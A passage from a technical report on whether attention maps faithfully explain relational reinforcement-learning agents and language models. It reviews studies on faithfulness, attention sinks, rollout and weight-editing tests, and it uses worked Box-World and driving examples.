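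Hiding an object from the agent and removing it from the environment can even change the return in opposite directions. Suppose a driving agent like Leurent and Mercat's is waiting at a junction for another car to pass. If we hide the car, the agent may drive into it and earn less. If we remove the car, the agent can cross at full speed and earn more. To find out what an agent relies on, we should hide objects rather than remove them.

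Hiding an object also requires a rule for what replaces it. In Box-World, painting over only the lock would make the box's content look like a loose object the agent could pick up, so both pixels of the box must be painted over. Hiding the distractor this way leaves what looks like an ordinary level with fewer distractors, but hiding the correct box leaves a room with no gem, which never happens in training. Some of the +11.30 in the invented scene could therefore come from how the agent handles an unfamiliar room.

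Beechey and colleagues discuss several rules for hiding information from an agent and find problems with most of them. Retraining the agent without the information produces a different agent. A placeholder value means nothing to an agent that never learned to read it as "missing", and values borrowed from other states can create impossible scenes. They prefer to average the agent's action probabilities over all the states it visits that match what is still visible.

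The choice matters even in the road-sign example. The sign at the first junction also gives the distance, 10 miles, which appears nowhere else on the route. Under the averaging rule, a car that sees "10 miles" but not the arrow still turns right every time, because it always turns right at 10 miles. The arrow's action effect is then 0 instead of 0.5.

How long the object stays hidden also matters. The 2023 paper has one formula for hiding information in a single state and another for hiding it in every state. If we hide the correct lock for one step in Box-World, the agent may step the wrong way, see the lock again and turn back, and its undiscounted return barely changes. This is why the return effect defined above uses whole episodes.

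Hiding objects one at a time can also miss an object's effect when another object supplies the same information. Beechey and colleagues describe a second car that can choose its turn from either the arrow or the distance. At the second junction, hiding either one leaves the return at 9, but hiding both lowers it to 4, so each has a return effect of 0 alone and the two have an effect of 5 together. Their method uses Shapley values, which average an item's effect over every order in which the items could be revealed, and gives the arrow and the distance 2.5 each. For a relational agent, a return effect of 0 from hiding one object doesn't prove that the agent ignores it.

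### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output, from its plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it. People often confuse the two when they judge an explanation. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies equally to an attention arrow drawn from a key to a lock.

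They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need one. They also reject human-made answer keys, because these reflect what a model should have done, and an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. In the two-lock scene, the agent opens the distractor in 5% of episodes. A faithful explanation of those episodes would have to show what led it there, so a map that highlighted only the correct lock would be wrong, even though it would look better.

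Better human performance doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights meaningful words at random when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas and so make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse, even for researchers who know the difference. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) first say that a faithful measure must represent the true reasoning behind a model's decision. They then make this more precise by calling attention faithful if most of it falls on words that a human reader would consider relevant to the task. This is a test of plausibility. If a model based its answer on irrelevant words, attention that correctly identified those words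 would fail the test.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats pursuing plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical problem, because one purpose of human explanations is to persuade.

There is no agreed test for faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still assess it through indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail a strict yes-or-no standard, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. For a relational agent, one answer might be that in forward-branching levels, the lock with the largest weight in a specified attention head also has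 the largest action effect at least 90% of the time.

Faithfulness concerns the model's output, so it covers the action effect and the value effect but not the effect on return, which also depends on the world. A perfectly faithful explanation of the car's turn at the first junction would point to the arrow, even though the arrow makes no difference to the return there.

### Comparing maps with human gaze

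Some researchers have checked agents' maps against where people look. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed such comparison in this report and covers six Atari games. The agents learned with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their maps were saliency maps, not attention weights. The researchers made each map by blurring a small region of the screen, measuring how much the scores behind the action probabilities changed, and repeating this across the image.

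Guo and colleagues used eye-tracking data from expert players. The game had waited for these players between frames, so they had time to look around. The researchers trained a network on the data to predict where a person would look, which let them compare human and agent maps on screens that only the agents had reached. The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.562 with held-out gaze data. The maps of agents trained from different random seeds were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.924.

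Over 100 frames per game, the average correlation between the agents' maps and predicted gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it. Similarity to human gaze and game score rose together during training (average correlation 0.813). Almost anything that improves steadily with practice would correlate with the score, but Guo and colleagues included two controls, and similarity to a map of on-screen motion tracked the score much less closely (0.404). Across other training algorithms, agents with more human-like maps also tended to score higher, with an average correlation of 0.631 over five games.

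Two of their other results show why agreement with human gaze can't be used to measure faithfulness or effect on return. They trained agents with different discount factors, and the maps were most human-like at 0.9. In Breakout, the agent trained at 0.9 responded mainly to the ball, while the one trained at 0.9999 responded to the display of remaining lives. People rarely look at that display because they can remember the number. A faithful map of the second agent has to highlight the display, which lowers its score for similarity to people.

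The other result comes from frames just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps for these frames were less human-like than usual, which is consistent with the agent having missed something important. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, they were more human-like than usual, even though the agent was about to lose reward. In one frame, the agent responded to its own figure and a nearby ghost, much as a person would, and then ran into the ghost. Guo and colleagues describe this as good perception with a bad policy.

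### Asking people whether a map helps

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether saliency maps help people understand an image classifier for birds. They call the maps attention-based explanations, but they didn't study attention weights or reinforcement learning. They compared five kinds of saliency map, including Grad-CAM and LIME, with three other kinds of explanation. One measures how much a concept such as "striped" contributes to the classifier's answer, another lists features whose presence or absence is decisive, and the third shows what change to the image would have led to a different answer.

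They randomly assigned 180 people with no background in computer vision to nine groups, one for each kind of explanation and one that saw only the model's predictions. After a familiarisation period, participants judged which images the model would classify correctly. Groups that saw explanations based on concepts or on changes to the image did significantly better than the group with no explanation, but groups that saw saliency maps did not.

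Participants also rated the explanations from 0 to 9. Average usefulness ratings were 1.5 to 2.1 for the saliency maps and 6.1 to 7.4 for the other three. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of confidence or understandability. In a further test, people judged which of three networks was the most reliable, and the saliency maps again gave no advantage over no explanation.

Akula and Zhu wanted to know whether faithful maps help people. They chose image classification because earlier studies had found that maps of this kind agree with measures of feature importance there, and they relied on those studies instead of measuring faithfulness again. Their participants couldn't predict the model's mistakes from the maps. If the maps were faithful, the reason would be that people learn too little from seeing a highlighted region, even one that affected the output.

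## How a large weight can have little effect and a small weight a large one

Akula and Zhu asked whether people can use an accurate map. An attention map can also mislead careful readers, because an object's effect on the agent's action depends on its weight, its value vector and the layers after attention. Much of the evidence comes from language models, which apply the same attention formula to words. It shows how weights can fail to match effects, but not how often this happens in relational agents.

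### The value vector

Suppose a driving agent's output row gives three cars weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For simplicity, assume the rest of the network responds only to one number, which measures how strongly the weighted mixture of the cars' value vectors favours braking. Each car's contribution to that number is its weight times an amount set by its value vector.

| Car | Weight | Action-relevant value | Contribution to braking |
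|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

The total is 0.37. Car B has less than a third of car A's weight but contributes nearly six times as much. Car C has the smallest weight, yet its contribution is larger in magnitude than car A's and has the opposite sign.

Even a car's contribution does not measure its effect on the action, because hiding the car also changes the other cars' weights. If we delete car A and the other two scores stay the same, B's weight rises to 0.67 and C's to 0.33, and the total becomes 1.00. Car A contributed 0.07 in favour of braking, but its presence lowered the total by 0.63 because it reduced B's weight.

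Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what each entity adds to the mixture. In the models they studied, a matrix $W_O$ carries a head's output back to the model's main vectors. The matrix acts on each term of the sum separately, so the vector that entity $j$ adds has the length

$$\lVert w_{ij}\, v_j W_O \rVert = w_{ij}\, \lVert v_j W_O \rVert$$

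They compared this length with the plain weight in BERT, an early language model with 144 attention heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Many heads give a very large weight to a marker that separates one stretch of text from the next. But the marker's transformed vectors are short, so it adds little. The rank correlation between its weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69.

For ordinary words, the same correlation was only −0.06. Vector lengths were typically within 22% of a head's average. Differences that small usually wouldn't reverse a twofold difference in weight, but they could reverse a smaller one. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones but nearly the same weights. BERT therefore limits the influence of common words through vector length, which an attention map doesn't show.

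The Box-World agent normalises its value vectors, so each has a length of 8 unless the normalisation includes a learned rescaling. Without rescaling, no value vector can be very short, but one can still point in a direction that the later layers ignore. In the row worked by hand earlier, the blue key has a weight of 0.117 and the blue lock 0.867. Suppose the next layer responds only to the sum of the first and fourth entries of the mixture. That sum is 2 for the key's value vector, (1, −1, −1, 1), and 0 for the lock's, (1, −1, 1, −1). After weighting, the key contributes 0.23 and the lock contributes nothing, although the two vectors are equally long.

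Equal lengths may not last, either. The two-layer network that follows attention can stretch some directions and shrink others.

We can check for this problem using only numbers the network already computes. We can rank entities by the length of the vector each one adds or, better, by how much that vector changes the difference between two actions' scores. If this ranking differs from the ranking by weight, the attention map is a poor guide to what attention passes on.

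### Attention sinks

Each row of weights must sum to 1, so when nothing in the scene is relevant to a head, weight often collects on a token that carries little information. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) studies these attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. In language models, the sink is usually the first token.

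One study measured attention sinks by averaging the weight that the first token receives in each head and counting the heads where this average exceeds 0.3. In the language model LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads exceeded this threshold on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. The first token's key vector is short, but it points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which produces high scores. Its value vector is also short, so the token adds little to the weighted sum of values despite its large weight.

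Gu and colleagues also trained small models with an extra learned key whose value vector they fixed at zero. The sinks moved from the first token to this key, which received more than 30% of the attention in 73% of heads. Weight on a zero vector adds nothing to a head's output, yet the models predicted text as well as before. When Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, the share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to 0.4%, again with no loss in performance. The sinks returned when they normalised that function's weights.

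Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a softmax model needs a sink for one kind of task. In this task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. A single-layer model with a small enough error must put nearly all its weight on the start token at every position except the trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must do so at some position. Attention without normalisation can solve the task exactly with no weight on the start token.

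A driving agent might similarly need a head that does nothing unless a car is close. Ran-Milo's proof doesn't apply directly here, because it assumes a text with a start token that has no content. In Box-World, the floor is the obvious place for spare weight. If 100 floor cells each had a weight of 0.008, they would hold 80% of the row's total weight, but none would look bright on an attention map. A map with arrows only between objects would leave out the weight on the floor.

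After the other cars had passed, Leurent and Mercat's agent put its attention weight on its own car. The weight alone doesn't show whether the car was a sink, meaning an object that receives weight but has little effect on the output, because the car's value vector can carry its position and speed, which the agent needs.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, examined a similar question in a robot-control policy that plans 50 actions at a time. Earlier work had called the first and last action tokens sinks because they receive extra attention. But their value vectors were within 4% of the average length for action tokens, and each added about one and a half times as much to the output of attention as an average action token. A marker at the start of the input was much closer to a sink. In one layer, it received 78% of the attention, but its value vector had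 a length of only 0.73, compared with medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for words. Even so, editing the marker's value in closed-loop tests changed how often the robot succeeded.

In a heatmap of the attention matrix, a sink appears as a column that is bright in nearly every row and stays bright as the scene changes. We should also check that the token's value vector is short or nearly constant before concluding that the weight has little effect.

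### Weights have no sign

An object can make an action more likely or less likely, but its weight is positive either way. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, devised a test for this problem. They take the input with the largest weight, hide it, and check whether the model becomes less confident in its original answer. For an agent, let $a^*$ be the action it would choose with everything visible and $k$ the object with the largest weight. The change in confidence is

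$$\Delta C_k(o) = \pi(a^* \mid o) - \pi(a^* \mid o_{-k})$$

If $\Delta C_k$ is negative, the agent is more confident in the action without the object. The map has then highlighted an object that counted against the action, which Liu and colleagues call a faithfulness violation.

They ran the test on models that classify text or answer questions, some about images. They hid inputs in three ways and averaged the results, because any one way can itself distort a model's output. They also tried multiplying each weight by its gradient, which measures how quickly the model's confidence in its answer would change if the weight grew. The gradient is negative if the confidence would fall. The table gives the share of cases with a violation.

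| Score for each input | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight alone | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

In 28% to 40% of cases, the input with the largest weight counted against the answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that an explanation needs a sign. But in the last row, the size of the gradient, which is never negative, reduced violations at least as much as the sign did. So plain weights must fail partly because they pick out the wrong inputs. Weights multiplied by vector lengths, as in Kobayashi and colleagues, did about as badly as plain weights.

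The two-lock scene would pass the test, because the correct lock has the largest weight and the agent can't choose that lock when it is hidden. The test would miss the distractor, which has almost as much weight but counts against the agent's choice. For an agent, repeating the test for every object that stands out on the map would be better.

The sign also depends on the action, so a car that makes braking more likely makes accelerating less likely. Since the test is about the chosen action, an object that makes the agent more likely to choose a bad action passes it, even though the object's effect on return is negative.

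As Liu and colleagues added non-linear layers to their text models, violations became more common with almost every method. A relational agent usually has several such layers, so an object's influence can change in more ways.

### Residual connections, repeated blocks and pooling

The residual connection adds the attention output to an entity's old vector. If the old vector is much longer than the output, attention barely changes the entity's representation, however concentrated the weights are. When an agent has several attention blocks, a map of one block's weights also doesn't show what information the attended entities had already received from other entities in earlier blocks.

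Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way of combining the maps, called attention rollout. Let $W^{(\ell)}$ be the matrix of weights in block $\ell$, averaged over heads, and $I$ the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For $L$ blocks, rollout is

$$\hat W^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat W^{(L)}\, \hat W^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat W^{(1)}$$

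The identity matrix represents the residual connection, and the formula assumes that each entity keeps half of its old content. Multiplying the matrices takes the product of the weights along each path from an original entity $j$ to a final entity $i$ and adds up these products.

In the first block of an invented two-block example, the green key's cell gives a weight of 0.8 to the gem and 0.2 to itself, while the blue key's cell attends only to itself. After this block, the green key's cell counts as 60% itself and 40% gem. In the second block, the blue key's cell gives a weight of 0.9 to the green key and 0.1 to itself. It keeps 55% of its own content and takes 45% from the green key's cell, so it ends up as 55% itself, 27% green key and 18% gem, even though it never attends directly to the gem.

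Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer language model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, much as one measures an action effect. In the first layer, the output token's weights had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with these changes. In the other five layers, the averages were between −0.11 and 0.29. Rollout over all six layers reached a correlation of 0.71.

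Rollout's advantage over plain attention weights was much smaller in a larger pretrained model that Abnar and Zuidema had tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for plain weights. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. Measuring its accuracy in driving scenes would require tests that remove or alter objects.

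Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the two-layer network after each mixture. It can't show an object counting against an action, because every number in it is positive or zero. The equal split between old and new content is also a convention, and the real proportions can differ between entities. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" to refer to the spread of information that rollout describes, not to how the model's internal vectors change.

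Attention rollout also gives the same map whichever output we want to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers. For the Box-World agent, it therefore couldn't separate an object's effect on the choice of action from its effect on the value estimate.

Max-pooling is also a problem for this agent, because an object can have a large share in a final entity that passes no features to the policy. An agent with an output token avoids this problem because only the token's row in $R$ matters.

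Several signs that a weight may not match its effect are visible without altering the agent. The maps of different blocks may highlight different objects, or the new vector may be short compared with the old one. Readers can also count how many of the 26 pooled features each entity supplies. If an entity supplies none after the last block, a bold arrow into it can't have affected the move through that entity.

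### Entities that are not objects

People who label a map assume that each entity contains the object they see there. In Box-World, each entity covers several pixels, and six of the nine entities that contain a given lock away from the walls also contain the content beside it. When a key attends to "the lock", the content may be what matters, since it determines whether the box is worth opening.

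The number of entities per object also distorts comparisons. If the convolutional layers use no padding, only one entity covers the corner of the image that shows the held key, while nine cover a loose key in the middle of the room. If all these entities had the same score, the loose key would receive nine times as much weight as the held key. Adding up the weights over an object's cells wouldn't remove this imbalance, and it would count a cell twice if it contained two objects.

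Other agents use a slot encoder, which learns to divide an image among a fixed number of vectors called slots. A slot can hold parts of two objects or share one object with another slot, and a weight on such a slot is as ambiguous as a weight on a cell.

Attention further mixes information between cells. After the first block, the cell over a key may contain information about a lock, so "key" no longer fully describes it. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, criticised earlier studies of language models for ignoring this. In BERT, they trained a function to match each word's internal vector to the original word. They could still identify most words, though less reliably in later layers. Each vector took in a lot from other words, mostly nearby ones, but the original word usually remained the largest single contributor. Labelling a cell by the object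 beneath it is therefore more reliable in an early block than in a late one.

Zheng and colleagues cite work by Darcet and colleagues, who found that image networks can store results of their internal computation in patches that carry little information of their own. A patch of floor that is bright in an attention map could be such a store or a sink, or it could overlap with a nearby object.

We can find out which entities contain information about an object by changing its colour and checking which entity vectors change before the first attention block. The map's labels are unreliable if any of the cells that change are labelled as floor or as another object. Repeating the comparison after each block shows how far the object's information has spread.

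### Different weights with the same output

Different sets of attention weights can produce the same mixture of value vectors. Suppose three entities have single-entry value vectors of 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a mixture of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle entity has the largest weight in the first case and the smallest in the second, but the later layers receive the same input.

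Brunner and colleagues proved that such alternatives must exist when there are enough entities. A change $\delta_j$ to each weight in row $i$ leaves the mixture the same and the weights valid if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \delta_j v_j = 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{N} \delta_j = 0, \qquad w_{ij} + \delta_j \ge 0$$

The first condition gives one equation for each of the $d_v$ entries of a value vector, and the second adds one more, so the $N$ weights can change in at least $N - d_v - 1$ independent directions. Softmax weights are always above 0, so a small enough step in any of these directions also meets the third condition. With 64-dimensional values, each Box-World row has at least $100 - 64 - 1 = 35$ such directions for 100 entities and at least 79 for 144 entities.

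The real number is probably higher, because the agent computes each value vector from the 26 numbers that describe an entity. If the network adds no learned constants to the value vectors, they span at most 26 dimensions, which raises the minimum to $100 - 26 - 1 = 73$. By contrast, an agent with 15 vehicles in view has no guaranteed alternatives once its value vectors have at least 14 entries.

These counts don't show how far the weights can move or which objects would gain or lose weight. Many of the directions may only shift weight from one patch of floor to another, which wouldn't change how anyone reads the map. Brunner and colleagues also note that a row has little room to change if nearly all its weight is on one entity, because the other weights can't fall below 0.

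The limit is stricter in Box-World. Normalised value vectors all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere, and no point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it. If a row puts all its weight on one lock, no other weights would therefore give the same output, unless another entity had the same value vector. The boldest arrows on a Box-World map are less open to this objection than rows whose weight is spread over many cells.

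For longer inputs, Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that has no influence on the mixture, and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT, whose value vectors have 64 entries, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and differed more as texts got longer. It lacked ordinary attention's peak on the separator marker in the middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found from vector lengths.

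Effective attention weights can be negative, so they are no longer shares of a mixture. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction, called efficient attention, which keeps the weights positive and summing to 1.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) disputes the argument from non-uniqueness on the grounds that Brunner and colleagues analysed only how a head mixes the value vectors and ignored how queries and keys produce the weights. The model can have an alternative set of weights only if some query and keys could produce it, and the size of the key vectors limits which sets they can produce.

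The same reasoning applies to Box-World. Assuming no learned constants, if we hold the keys fixed and vary the query, the scores in a row can change in at most 26 independent directions, because each entity has only 26 numbers. A row of 100 weights that sum to 1 can change in 99 independent directions, so the agent cannot produce most of the alternative weights that would leave the mixture the same.

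This makes the weights less arbitrary than the proof suggests, but they still don't measure effect. With three cars and value vectors of two or more entries, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would normally be the only weights that produce their mixture. The car with a weight of 0.7 could still contribute least to braking.

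## Testing by changing the attention weights

A car with an attention weight of 0.7 can contribute less to braking than a car with a weight of 0.2, and the attention map would not show this. We can find out by changing weights inside a trained network and running the rest of it as before. Because the object stays in the observation, this edit tests one route through the network rather than the object itself. If we cut the attention from an agent's output token to a car and the action stays the same, the agent may still depend on the car, because another head can carry the same information.

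### Five ways to edit a row

The three cars from the previous section show how the edits differ. Their weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their value vectors favour braking by 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0, and the weighted total is 0.37.

| Edit | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Total for braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Swap the weights of A and B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.32 |
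| Search for other weights with the same total | 0 | 0.457 | 0.543 | 0.37 |
| Delete the largest weight and rescale the rest | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| Drop weights below a fifth of the largest and rescale | 0.778 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Keep the weights, set A's value to zero | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Keep the weights, set B's value to zero | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.03 |

Shuffling the weights shows whether it matters which entity gets which weight. Here it does, since the five other arrangements change the total by 0.30 to 0.95. But a shuffle changes several weights at once, so it can't show which car caused the change.

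Searching for different attention weights that give the same output tests whether only one set of weights can produce it. In the table, car A's weight drops from the largest to zero, and the total stays at 0.37. This example doesn't show that the network could produce the new weights from a real scene.

Deleting a weight also raises the others, whereas setting a value to zero leaves them unchanged. Deleting A's weight changes the total by 0.63, but zeroing A's value changes it by only 0.07. Deleting B's weight and rescaling changes the total by 0.41, to −0.04, so A looks more important than B under deletion. Under zeroing, B looks nearly six times as important as A.

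The Box-World agent normalises its value vectors, so zeroing one gives the later layers an input they don't normally receive in training. Copying in a value vector from another scene avoids this, but gives the network wrong information instead of none.

Dropping the small weights tests only whether the network needs them. The test would still succeed even if the ranking of the remaining entities were completely wrong.

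### The dispute in language processing

In 2019, language researchers began to argue about whether attention weights explain a model's answers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. In these models, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single row of attention weights mixes these vectors, and one more layer turns the mixture into an answer. Because a single row feeds the output, this design is closer to an agent with an output token than to the Box-World agent.

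If the weights explain the answer, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace removed each word in turn and measured the change in the output by total variation, as in the action effect. They compared these changes with the weights using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures rank the words identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The average correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across tasks and classes. For negative sentences in one sentiment task it was 0.34, which means the two measures agreed on the order of about 67% of word pairs.

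Removing a word can be criticized as a measure of its importance, and Jain and Wallace don't treat it as the truth. They also accept that many irrelevant words could add noise to a rank correlation. But in nearly all tasks, word removal agreed with a gradient measure much better than either agreed with the attention weights, which noise alone would not explain.

They then shuffled each text's weights 100 times, keeping the word vectors fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. For one negative film review, which the model had given a 1% probability of being positive, the median change was 0.006. Small changes were common even when one word had a very large weight.

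Their last test was a search. In its simplest form, with $w$ the original weights and $\tilde w$ the new ones, it is

$$\max_{\tilde w}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde w, w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|\,p(y \mid \tilde w) - p(y \mid w)\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no word has weight in both. The second expression limits how much the probabilities of the answers $y$ can change, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. Jain and Wallace often found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum. In the film review, they could move the emphasis from "waste" to "was" with practically no change in the prediction.

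The results of one task, detecting diabetes from hospital notes, supported using attention weights as explanations. A few words strongly indicated the diagnosis, and changing the weights in positive cases changed the model's output.

Serrano and Smith reached a similarly sceptical conclusion in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) after testing in several ways whether attention weights track a word's impact on the prediction. According to Tutek and Šnajder's summary, they found that attention is not a fail-safe indicator of importance.

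Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Tutek and Šnajder report two main objections. One is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one, so the existence of an alternative map doesn't refute the original. The other concerns where the alternative comes from. Jain and Wallace adjusted the weights of each text directly, while a real model has to compute them from the text. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a whole second model to give the same predictions as the first with attention as different as possible, by minimising

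$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{JSD}(w_a, w_b)$$

Here $a$ is the new model, $b$ is the original, TVD is the total variation distance between their predictions, and $\lambda$ sets how much a difference in attention counts. Models with very different attention existed, but training seldom produced them, even when the objective rewarded that difference.

Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment and found it hard to interpret. A model that has to copy another model's predictions, including its mistakes, will probably learn the same patterns in the data and so end up with similar weights. If its weights do differ, someone still has to decide whether they highlight another good reason for the prediction or a bad one.

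Jain and Wallace showed that different attention weights can produce the same prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that training constrains which weights a network learns. They can both be right. A network could learn the same weights every time it is trained and still give the largest weight to a word that has almost no effect on the prediction.

Tutek and Šnajder's more useful contribution is an explanation of why shuffling often does so little. In these models the final layer is linear, so the output score is a weighted average of the scores that each word's vector would produce alone:

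$$W_d \sum_t w_t h_t + b_d = \sum_t w_t\,(W_d h_t + b_d)$$

where $h_t$ is the vector at word $t$, and $W_d$ and $b_d$ are the final layer's learned numbers. The recurrent network passes information along the text before attention is applied, so even a neutral word's vector can contain the verdict on the whole sentence. If every vector produces nearly the same score, any set of weights gives nearly the same average.

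They tested this by training models with an added penalty, called tying, that keeps each vector close to the input vector for its word. The table gives F1 scores and the points lost when they replaced the trained weights. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | F1 with trained weights | Loss with equal weights | Loss with shuffled weights | Loss with shuffled weights, after tying |
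|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences | 84.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| World or business news | 95.9 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 88.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 | 43.3 |
| Baseball or hockey | 90.9 | 9.8 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 92.4 | 21.6 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

Tying lowered performance by at most 1.2 points compared with the trained weights, and in the baseball and hockey task it raised performance by half a point. After tying, the models depended much more on which word got which weight. Extra recurrent layers reduced this dependence. In a preliminary test on sentence sentiment, the loss from shuffling fell from 5.0 points with one layer to 0.7 with three.

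A relational agent's attention blocks mix information between entities, so editing the attention weights in a late block may have little effect even when the agent depends heavily on an object. Editing the weights in the first block is a better test of the object labels on the attention map.

### An Atari agent with a bottleneck

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) describes an agent in which information has fewer ways around the attention weights. Convolutional layers and a memory turn each Atari frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell has a key and a value, both extended with 64 fixed numbers that encode the cell's position. Each of four attention heads computes 540 weights, one per cell, and returns the weighted sum of the values as a single vector. The rest of the agent receives only these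 four vectors, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward. The content of the current frame therefore has to pass through the four vectors, which hold 736 numbers in total, compared with 64,800 numbers of content in the grid.

The queries come from the agent's memory of the previous step, not the current frame, so this is not self-attention and the map does not link objects to each other. But each head's row, like the row of an output token, shows what goes into the decision. The bottleneck reduced the agent's performance little, if at all. Its median score over 57 games was 407% of a human's, while a deeper network without a bottleneck reached 285%.

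Mott and colleagues wanted to check that the agent used the bright parts of its maps. They set every weight below a fraction $t$ of the row's largest weight to zero and rescaled the rest:

$$\tilde w_j = \begin{cases} w_j & \text{if } w_j \ge t \cdot \max_m w_m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad w'_j = \frac{\tilde w_j}{\sum_m \tilde w_m}$$

The agent then played whole games with the edited weights, so this is a closed-loop test, and the game score measures the return directly. Mott and colleagues report that performance did not degrade for any $t$ up to 0.1. The scores at $t = 0.1$, over 15 runs, as a share of the normal score were:

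| Game | Score with small weights removed |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

These figures are compatible with no loss, but the uncertainties are so large that they are also compatible with a loss of about a third in Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man. "No large loss" would therefore be a safer summary.

The cutoff depends on the largest weight, so the edit can remove very different amounts of weight. Suppose one cell has a weight of 0.1 and the other 539 share the remaining 0.9 equally, at about 0.0017 each. At $t = 0.1$ the cutoff is 0.01, and the edit removes 90% of the weight. With the three cars, the cutoff would be 0.07 and the edit would remove nothing. Mott and colleagues found both sharply peaked and diffuse heads. Passing this test at $t = 0.1$ may mean very little for an agent that attends to a handful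 of objects, because the edit may remove almost no weight.

In the four Atari games, the result suggests that the agent doesn't need the lowest weights in its attention maps. This gives some support to looking only at the high weights, but it doesn't show that each high weight matters. If a head puts a weight of 0.5 on the ball and 0.4 on the score display, the test keeps both, whether or not the display has any effect.

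Mott and colleagues also put a fake fish into Seaquest frames, and the agent attended to it and fired at it. For Ms. Pac-Man, they compared the agent's attention maps with saliency maps made by blurring small areas of a frame. One head's bright area matched the area where blurring changed the policy, and another's matched the area where it changed the value estimate. This kind of evidence can separate effects on actions from effects on value estimates, which the threshold test can't do, but the published example covers only one frame.

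### Inverting a mask

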